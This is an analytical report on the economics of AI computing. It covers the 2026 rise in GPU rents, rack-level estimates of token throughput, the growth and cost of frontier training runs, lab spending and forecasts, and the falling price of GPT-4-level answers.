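### Slow beside algorithms, fast beside transistors

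AI chips have improved faster than the transistors inside them. By Dally's figures, better manufacturing made chips three times as fast over 12 years, or about 10 percent faster a year, and TSMC's newest transistors probably cost more than the previous generation's. Most of the chips' 49 percent yearly gain in performance per dollar must therefore come from something other than better manufacturing.

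Estimates differ on how much faster algorithms have improved than chips. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13× a year. If chips contributed 1.49× of that, everything else, including better algorithms, smaller models and lower margins, contributed nearly 9×. But in Patel and Han's controlled training runs, better recipes and data cut compute needs by only 1.57× a year, hardly more than the gain from chips.

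Peak speed may also understate how much newer chips improve inference. The B300 appeared about three years after the H100, so the twelvefold gain per dollar on Qwen3.5 amounts to 2.3× a year, within the 2× to 3× range for pretraining algorithms. This result covers one model on one kind of work, and some of the gain came from software. The B300 ran the model with 4-bit numbers, which required new circuits from Nvidia and methods for keeping a model accurate at such low precision.

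## The GPU shortage of 2026 and the rising rent of computing power

Many AI companies rent chips by the hour instead of buying them, so their computing costs depend on demand for those chips. By one measure, the rent on Nvidia's B200 nearly quadrupled between March and December 2026, although the chip got no faster.

GPU rents rose during the shortage, although six months before it most people in the market had assumed they would fall steeply, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Newer chips do more work per dollar, which normally pushes down the rent on older ones. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three, the investor Tunguz (2026) reported in April.

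### How far rents rose

Ornn, a company that tracks the price of computing, bases its index on completed rentals. Tunguz quotes the index for the spring. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) gives both Ornn's and SemiAnalysis's figures for the autumn.

| 2026 | B200 rent per hour, Ornn | B200 rent per hour, SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 | – |
| Late April | $4.95 | – |
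| Early September | $6.38 | $5.52 |
| Early December | $8.92 | $6.62 |

Both rent series rise, but over the last three months Ornn's rose 40 percent and SemiAnalysis's only 20 percent. A third provider, Silicon Data, found that the B200 rent for immediate use rose 28 percent from May to November, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, while Ornn's rose 80 percent over a slightly longer period. It is therefore much more certain that rents rose than by how much.

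Rents for older chips also rose, but unevenly. The H200 rented for about $2.03 an hour in early March, according to Tunguz's figures, and $6.53 in late November. The H100's rent seems to have risen much less. One index of completed rentals put it at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, and Karpathy had paid about $3 an hour per chip in January to train his copy of GPT-2.

The indexes differ partly because their providers count different things. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in the same October week, the median advertised price to rent an H100 was $3.53 an hour, 29 percent above the $2.74 that renters paid on the other index. The advertised figure came from 36 listings by 34 companies, and a listing counts even if nobody accepts it. The index of completed rentals gives more weight to large deals, where buyers can negotiate. The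 two also covered slightly different days, so 29 percent is only a rough guide to the usual gap between advertised and paid prices.

Contract length matters even more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data-centre owners earn each year per megawatt of capacity. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, three-year contracts over $20 million, and five-year contracts $9.7 to $18.7 million. Building that megawatt cost $8.6 to $11.4 million a year, spread over five years. Customers who commit for longer take on the risk that rents will fall, and they pay less in return. Some of the difference may also reflect when the parties signed.

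Silicon Data's figures also show smaller increases for longer contracts. The B200's rent for immediate use rose 28 percent, while the price of a 12-month contract rose 22 percent and that of a 24-month contract rose 14 percent. One would expect this if buyers and sellers thought the shortage would ease.

### What a doubled rent cancels

The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49 percent a year, measured by purchase price. If rents double, they cancel

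log 2 ÷ log 1.49 = 1.74 years

of that progress, or about 21 months. The 3.9-fold rise in Ornn's B200 index would cancel 3.4 years.

Moving to a better chip didn't necessarily make computing cheaper. Renting a B200 in December cost 4.4 times as much per hour as renting an H200 in March, but provided only about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations, so each operation cost nearly twice as much. Only companies that could use the B200's 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks, got about as much computing per dollar as before.

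The extra money went to whoever owned the chips. A B200 that cost $35,000 would need nearly 21 months of constant use to earn back its price at $2.31 an hour, but less than five and a half months at $8.92. The owner also has to pay for the server, the building and the electricity. Companies that already owned their chips, or had signed long contracts before the shortage, kept their old costs. Hourly rents therefore measure the cost of getting more computing at short notice, which can be far above the average cost of the computing in use.

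### The cuts of late November

Rents began to fall in November. SpaceX, which owns large AI data centres and rents chips to Anthropic and Google, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Large customers were already paying about that much, so the cut removed the premium that small customers had paid because chips were scarce. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX offered them to new customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the going rate.

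By then Ornn's index had fallen from its peak by 24 percent for the B300, 16 percent for the H200 and about 9 percent for the B200. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said some AI startups had rented more servers than they needed.

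One cause of the dip was probably a new American rule that stops Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in foreign data centres. Its effect may be small. The head of one rental company told reporters that the rule might return a gigawatt of computing to the market, too little to cause a large glut. Сизов reports that Ornn's head of markets called the dip a one-time event and that Silicon Data's head of research had found no effect on demand.

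SpaceX also had its own reasons to cut prices first, since most of its leases are short and many of Nvidia's next chips will arrive in 2027. Elon Musk, its chief executive, replied that its average rent was rising, because tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive while groups of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk is a seller in this market, but late-November prices were indeed mixed. In the week to 28 November, the rental price of the B200 rose 4.7 percent to $9.52 and that of the B300 fell 5.7 percent to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

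So far the cuts look more like a drop from a peak than the end of the shortage. Even after them, Ornn's B200 rent was 40 percent higher than three months earlier.

### How many tokens a rack can produce

Judging whether the shortage is likely to last requires an estimate of how much work the world's chips can do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) calculates how many tokens per second Nvidia's newest chips could produce if they all ran the same large model.

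The model is Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. The hardware is a GB200 rack, whose 72 chips can together do 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and read 576 terabytes of memory per second. A typical request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

A model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, it processes all the input at once and stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and for each new token it must read its parameters and the cache from memory.

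Chips can calculate and move data at the same time, so each stage takes roughly as long as the slower of the two:

time = the larger of (calculating time, data-moving time)

Suppose the rack serves B requests together, a group that engineers call a batch. In prefill, each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. For one request this takes

2 × 32 billion × 8,000 ÷ (7.2 × 10^17) = 0.0007 seconds

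or 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, brings the total to about 1 millisecond. The rack also has to read all of the parameters, 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, but it does this once for the whole batch, in 0.9 milliseconds. With more than a request or two, prefill is limited by arithmetic.

Decode, by contrast, is memory-bound, meaning that faster arithmetic would not speed it up. Reading the parameters again takes 0.87 milliseconds for each new token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes at least 868 milliseconds, however many requests share the reads. Each request also has its own cache, which must be read too. Epoch AI puts the cache at 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, which implies 298 megabytes for the average of 8,500 tokens during the answer. (The article gives 265 megabytes, but with either figure, reading the cache takes about 0.5 milliseconds over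 the whole answer.) The arithmetic takes only about 0.3 milliseconds per request.

| Stage | Calculating, milliseconds | Moving data, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens in | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens out | 0.3 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |
| Both | 1.3 × B | 869 + 0.5 × B |

Operators can run the two stages side by side, so that prefill for new requests uses the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle. The larger total in the bottom row then sets the speed. With 100 requests, moving data takes 919 milliseconds and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. With 1,000 requests, it takes 1,369 milliseconds, but output rises to 730,000 tokens per second because ten times as many users share each reading of the parameters. The two totals are equal at about 1,090 requests. Beyond that point, arithmetic limits the rack to about 770,000 tokens per second,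 and adding users slows everyone down without increasing output.

Epoch AI itself calculates a crossover of 869 requests and a limit of about 670,000 tokens per second. These figures differ because the article first puts the arithmetic in decode at 0.3 milliseconds per request but then uses 0.5 in the total, apparently repeating the figure for moving data.

Both versions underestimate the time attention takes. Each request has its own cache, so the attention steps of different requests can't share work as easily. If these steps run separately, each request takes about 0.8 milliseconds for the parameters, 0.3 for attention in prefill and 0.5 for attention in decode. The total is 1.6 milliseconds, or 625,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI's fuller calculation, which also includes a small model that drafts tokens in advance, gives 610,000 in one place and 640,000 in another.

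These small discrepancies hardly affect the conclusion, because real racks fall well short of these limits. Epoch AI adjusted its model to match 111 InferenceX benchmark runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5. In the best fit, chips reached 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their memory speed, with an added delay of 5 milliseconds per token. That lowers a rack's output to about 400,000 tokens per second.

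### From one rack to the world

Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 of the faster GB300 racks by the end of 2025. Together they could produce about 20 billion output tokens per second and made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

The result depends heavily on input length. With 25,000 tokens of input, typical of AI agents that write software, output falls to 6 billion tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens, 16 times the original input, it falls to 500 million, a fortieth of the original output. The fall is so steep because the computation for attention during prefill grows with the square of the input length.

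The model probably overestimates how much arithmetic agents need in real use and underestimates how much they depend on memory, because it treats every request as new. An agent usually sends the same long text again and again with a little added, so the operator can keep the cache from the previous step. This avoids most of the prefill but fills up memory.

Demand is harder to estimate. Epoch AI used several stand-ins:

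- Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, most of them probably input. At eight tokens in for every one out, that would be about 130 million output tokens.
- Exponential View, a technology newsletter, put the total for all providers at about 5 billion tokens per second.
- Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or very roughly 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers could spend $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the 14 million or so software engineers who use AI daily worked at these rates, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second.

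The Blackwell chips could meet all of this demand if inputs were short, but with 128,000-token inputs they could meet only the lowest estimates of demand from software engineers.

The growth rates are more worrying for buyers. Epoch AI expected supply to grow about 3.4× a year, while the token counts from Google and Exponential View had each grown about 10× a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows about 2.9× a year. If demand started at 4 billion tokens per second and supply at 20 billion, demand would catch up after about 18 months. If longer inputs reduced the starting supply to 6 billion, demand would catch up in under five months.

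But the 10× growth in tokens doesn't measure growth in demand for a fixed model. Google and the other providers did process those tokens, so supply must have kept up, probably through smaller models and more efficient software. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models were. Prices also changed, and people use more tokens when they are cheaper. Kimi K2.6 may also differ considerably from the closed models that handle most requests. The comparison supports the view that large models would become scarce, but it can't show when the shortage began.

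*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the cost of renting chips rose in 2026 while token prices fell, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for customers. Epoch AI had expected a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models.

### How fast capacity is growing

Later figures suggest that raw computing power is growing more slowly than 3.4× a year. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of all AI chips has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, and separately estimates that it tripled in 2025. But the capacity sold each quarter has grown only 2.5× a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If sales keep growing at that pace and old chips stay in use, growth in total capacity will also slow towards 2.5× a year.

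This growth has to come from faster chips as well as more of them. JPMorgan estimated in June that shipments would rise from 10.1 million AI chips in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, as Parekh reports. Shipments would therefore grow 43 percent in 2027. For the computing power sold to grow 2.5× that year, the average chip would have to be 1.75 times as fast as in 2026.

Capacity for running AI agents, as measured by Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic capacity therefore supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

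The GB300 helps explain the difference. It is no faster than the GB200 at 8-bit arithmetic, but a rack of GB300s holds 20.7 terabytes of memory instead of 13.4, and a count of 8-bit operations does not reflect that improvement. Epoch AI expects the 4.6× pace to slow. Even if it continued, token use growing 10× a year would outpace it by a factor of more than two each year, unless models also became more efficient.

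### Memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory and packaging, the largest items in the cost of making a B200, also limit how many AI chips reach the market.

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory, and new factories take years to build. The memory uses more silicon per bit than ordinary memory, so a company that shifts production towards AI makes less memory for phones and computers, and a shortage in one market spreads to the other.

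Packaging capacity is similarly limited. The logic dies and memory stacks sit on a thin layer with wiring too fine for an ordinary circuit board, and TSMC does most of this packaging for Nvidia. The B200 has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, while the H100 has one logic die and five stacks, so each B200 uses more of the scarce memory and packaging capacity.

Judging by GPU rents, memory may be what customers lack most. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, and it rented for more than twice as much in the autumn. Some of that gap may be due to the prices coming from different indexes, about five weeks apart.

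The memory shortage raises rents mainly by limiting how many chips Nvidia and its rivals can deliver. Higher memory prices can't explain the rise by themselves. If the $2,900 of memory in a B200 doubled in price and Nvidia passed on the increase, the chip would cost about 8 percent more. An owner charging $8.92 an hour would earn back the extra $2,900 in two weeks.

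## The largest training runs and what they cost

Higher rents raised the price of a chip-hour in 2026, but the largest training runs had already been getting more expensive for years because each used far more chip-hours than the last. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, while xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known in September 2026.

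| Model | Release | Training compute, FLOP | Increase | Increase per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 67× | 4.4× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 25× | 4.0× |

Both steps are at the low end of Epoch AI's trend for frontier language models, whose training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90 percent interval 4× to 6×). The trend is less certain for recent models because companies have revealed little about them since early 2025. At 5× a year, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, ten times as much as Grok 4. Either a company has done such a run without publishing its size, or growth has slowed.

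The 5× trend describes the largest training runs, but the compute used to train the best models grew more slowly for a time. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more but did not clearly beat them.

### More chips, better chips and longer runs

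A run's compute is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the length of the run. The length has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, Epoch AI found. Chip speed has grown about 1.5× a year, judging by the B200, which does roughly 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100 from two years earlier. The number of chips must account for the rest:

5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.5) ≈ 2.4× a year

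On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for a little over half of the growth in training compute, better chips for a quarter and longer runs for a fifth. This split is rough, because developers don't all switch to new chips at once. Epoch AI, however, attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs.

Runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that starts early is stuck with old methods and, for the most part, old chips. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, and that chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year. In the simplest model of this choice, the best length for the run is 1 ÷ ln(g) years. With algorithms improving 3× a year and chips 1.35×, as Epoch AI assumes, that is

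1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) = 0.71 years

or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach this limit around May 2027, though its interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster progress makes the limit shorter. If algorithms improve 10× a year and chips 1.49×, it is only 4.4 months. Once runs stop getting longer, compute will grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×, unless developers add chips faster than before.

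### How to cost a training run

The simplest method is to multiply the chip-hours by a rental price. For a developer that owns its chips, the alternative is to count the value the chips lose during the run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, used both methods on models released up to 2023. Their formula for owned chips is

hardware cost = value of one chip at the start × chip-years used × 0.32

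The 0.32 is the rate at which a chip loses value as better ones appear. At that rate, a chip keeps 72 percent of its value after a year.

By a widely repeated estimate, which OpenAI has not confirmed, training GPT-4 took about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and lasted 90 to 100 days. That is roughly 6,500 chip-years. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, or $32,000 per chip including servers and networking. If training began two years after the A100 came out, the hardware was by then worth about $17,000 per chip. At a depreciation rate of 0.32 per year, the run used up 17,000 × 6,500 × 0.32, or about $35 million, of the hardware's value. Electricity brings the total close to their published estimate of $40 million.

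The $40 million is the cost of using the chips for three months, after which they can do other work, while the $800 million is the money needed before training could start. A third way to estimate the cost is to use rental prices, which made runs look about twice as expensive on average in this study, but large developers usually own their chips or negotiate lower rents.

On average, chips made up 44 percent of the hardware and energy cost of a training run, the rest of the servers 29 percent, the network between servers 17 percent and electricity 9 percent. These figures exclude staff. For four models, Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole development process, including experiments and staff. Pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total, hardware 47 to 64 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. The staff share changed little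 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The number of contributors OpenAI listed rose from 25 to 284, but the hardware cost of development also rose, from $4 million to $90 million.

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, or about 3× excluding models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost is harder to estimate. At 2.4×, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. That forecast now looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million, 12.5 times as much as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier. If the two estimates are comparable, costs grew 3× a year between the two models, and at that rate the largest run would have passed $1 billion in early 2026. Epoch AI's current estimate of cost growth is higher, at 3.5× a year.

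### DeepSeek-V3 for $5.6 million

In December 2024, DeepSeek published a much smaller figure for V3, a model that rivalled the best American ones on many tests. The company reported 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. At a rent of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.58 million

That is 57 days of training on 2,048 chips. The rent is hypothetical, as heise online's *DeepSeek* points out, and is used only to put a price on the hours.

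Some people doubted the number of hours, but it fits the size of the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that comes to

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Each chip must therefore have averaged about 330 trillion operations per second, a third of its rated 16-bit speed. That is normal for a well-run training job, and part of V3's training used faster 8-bit arithmetic.

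The $5.6 million figure leaves out most of what it took to develop V3. DeepSeek states in its paper that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes this caveat, which was missing from much of the public reaction. The figure also excludes staff costs and the price of buying 2,048 chips.

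*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better despite taking 30.84 million H100 hours to train, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3. V3's mixture-of-experts design can account for nearly all of that difference, because the two models trained on similar amounts of text and Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3. This algorithmic saving took longer to develop than the five months between the two releases. Mixture of experts was already several years old, and Meta had chosen not to use it.

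GPT-4 is a better comparison for judging the pace of progress. V3 came out 21 months later and took about a sixth as much compute. If the two were equally capable, the compute needed fell 2.8× a year, within the usual estimates of 2× to 3× for pretraining. V3 was better than the original GPT-4 at many tasks, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher. Still, V3 looks like a very good result on an existing trend, and it caused a shock largely because people compared the cost of its final run with other companies' total budgets.

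### The final run is a small part of research

Before a final run, a company tests ideas at smaller scales, generates training text and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of the research budget goes to final runs. They used reported figures for OpenAI and documents that two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published before going public.

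| Company | Period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

At these shares, total research compute costs four to ten times as much as the final runs. Cottier and colleagues assumed 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, so their estimates of development costs may be too low for newer models. If DeepSeek's spending followed the same pattern, its research compute would have cost $25 million to $58 million, compared with $5.6 million for V3's final run.

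Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, because they can read the leaders' papers, hire their staff or train on their models' answers. MiniMax seems to fit this idea and Z.ai does not. But a single video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and it could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that family of models, final runs make up about 12 percent of MiniMax's spending, the same as Z.ai's. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

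### Why savings go into larger runs

A developer whose methods improve threefold could build last year's model for a third of the compute. Frontier developers rarely stop there, partly because better methods make further spending more worthwhile. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a formula that shows why. They measure ability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time:

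time horizon = constant × (A × C)^γ

C is the training compute, A is the factor by which better methods multiply it, and γ is a fixed exponent. Suppose γ is 0.5 and A triples. The same budget then gives a time horizon 1.7 times as long (the square root of 3), and each extra dollar of compute adds 1.7 times as many minutes as before.

The formula fits two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, fairly well over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with some levelling off at the top of that range. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points however good the methods are. Paying for more compute so that a model can finish longer tasks makes sense if customers pay much more for a model that can finish a day's work than for one that can finish an hour's.

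Competition also discourages companies from spending less when methods improve. Methods spread through papers, open models and people changing jobs, and Epoch AI notes that large companies copy small ones as well as the reverse. If one company responds to a threefold gain by cutting its budget to a third, it ends up with the same model as before, while a rival with the same method and its old budget has three times the effective compute. Even DeepSeek wanted more chips. Its chief executive said the problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips to China and had never been money.

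Each generation of GPT before GPT-5 had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous large model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing the earlier pattern would take about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining compute.

OpenAI instead put its effort into post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training, and the new techniques for reasoning models gave the same performance with $20 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training. OpenAI could have applied these techniques to a larger model, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and Anthropic's models were already ahead at writing code.

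OpenAI saved money on the final run, but its projected research compute spending still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The saving is also hard to repeat. Post-training started so small that companies could multiply it many times at little cost. By one estimate it can grow tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would equal pretraining after eight months. Further increases would then noticeably raise the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

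### What the laboratories spend

AI companies pay for compute to serve customers as well as to do research. Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of that to research compute and $2.7 billion to inference, so compute made up about 70 percent of the total. In 2026 Anthropic reportedly spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than its compute bill for all of 2025.

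Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. OpenAI is still the larger buyer over the year as a whole. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, a fourfold increase each year.

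Some recent spending bought less computing than it would have a year earlier. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for chips in xAI's data centres, possibly well above the usual price. Developers also have to divide their chips between training and serving paying customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs.

Much of the money comes from lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of that debt to a company that buys Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75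 percent interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5 percent on the unprotected part, which is also repaid last.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The case supports that conclusion for a company whose revenue passed $47 billion a year by May 2026. It is weaker evidence about what lenders would do if revenue stalled, because Broadcom and Google backed much of the debt, and both profit from selling more chips.

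### If spending stopped growing

At 5× a year, training compute grows tenfold in 17 months. If spending stayed flat and chips kept improving at 1.49× a year, the same tenfold increase would take almost six years. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050.

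The change would probably be less abrupt than these rates suggest. A company that uses a tenth of its research compute for final runs could raise the share to half, which would make up for one year of growth at 5×. Chips also last for several years, so steady purchases would keep adding to the total for a while. Weaker demand would also put pressure on Nvidia's margin. If the price of a B200 fell from $35,000 to $15,000, a dollar would buy 2.3 times as much computing, equal to about two years of normal progress. Each of these gains can happen only once, and in the longer run flat sales could slow the improvement of chips, since Nvidia pays for new designs out of its revenue.

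A second limit is the supply of chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute, so for a time they can grow faster than the supply by taking a larger share. In an example from Epoch AI, the two start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

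After that, the largest training runs could grow no faster than the world's supply of computing power. To sustain growth of 4× a year with chips that improve 1.49× a year, the industry would have to multiply its investment by 2.7 every year. Investment would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029, roughly 7 percent of the present world economy.

### Forecasts to 2030

Forecasts of continued growth mostly concern what is physically possible. In 2024, Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be feasible by the end of the decade if a developer was willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, but only 400 times that used for Grok 4. Reaching it from Grok 4 by the end of 2030 would take growth of about 3× a year, well below the trend.

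Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* goes further and projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, or about 4× more each year. It too puts their cost at hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, as Epoch AI discloses, but the conclusions are the researchers' own. The projection depends on AI companies' revenue continuing to triple each year. So far revenue has grown faster than that. Anthropic's, for example, grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026.

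Other Epoch AI researchers expect a slowdown. Their main argument, made in September 2025, is that as projects grow to hundreds of billions of dollars, investors will want to see what one generation of models earns before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to build, which lengthens the wait between generations. Anthropic's borrowing in early 2026 is some evidence against the argument about investors, since lenders committed the money before the company's revenue surged.

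The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both expect the largest runs to cost hundreds of billions of dollars if growth continues, and both say this depends on revenue. Growth of 5× a year until 2030 seems unlikely on either view, because runs will stop getting longer and the leading companies will run out of chips to take over from others. Growth nearer 3× a year fits better with the world's chip supply, which has recently grown about that fast.

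Whitfill and colleagues estimated how a slowdown would affect AI's abilities, using OpenAI's spending projections, which imply slower compute growth from about 2028. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments that also need compute, so slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete. Models that complete month-long tasks with a 50 percent success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay would be seven years.

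These dates already look too late. The forecast starts from a time horizon that doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but METR reported in November 2026 that the doubling time had shortened to about 3.6 months. Compute growth had not sped up, so the time horizon does not follow compute as closely as the model assumes, possibly because the model leaves out research labour, including work by AI.

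## What GPT-4-level answers cost

The largest training runs keep getting more expensive, but the price of using a model with a given level of ability falls very quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Twenty-one months later, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model outperformed GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions at about one three-hundredth of the price.

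### The cheapest model that reaches a score

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, Epoch AI, 2025) tracks the lowest price of reaching a chosen benchmark score over time. A model joins the series only if it reaches the score and costs less than every earlier model that did. Its price is an average of the input and output prices, with input weighted three times as heavily, so GPT-4's is (3 × $30 + $60) ÷ 4, or $37.50. The slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of these prices gives the yearly rate of decline.

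On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in physics, chemistry and biology, the series for GPT-4's score looks like this:

| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
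| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

The fitted line falls 40× a year. Using only the first and last prices, the fall is 27× a year, because the line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. Almost all of the fall came in the first 14 months. The required score was also low, since each question has four options and guessing scores 25 percent.

The measured rate of price decline also depends on the test. Epoch AI's fitted prices imply that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell by about 16× a year on a test of general knowledge, 36× on a programming test and 77× in a contest where people vote for the better of two answers. Across six benchmarks and many milestones, the rates range from 9× to 900× a year, with a median of 50×.

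### Why the rates run from 9× to 900×

The rate of 900× a year is based on only four prices over seven months. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 53 percent on GPQA Diamond in May 2024 at $7.50 per million tokens, and Phi 4 got the same score in December at $0.12. These scores have a standard error of about 3 points, and a score just one point lower would have excluded Phi 4. With the next two qualifying models in its place, the rate would have been about 150× a year.

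At the other end, the 9× rates are for performance at the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already cost only $2 in March 2023. In October 2024, the cheapest model at that level on the general knowledge test cost $0.07.

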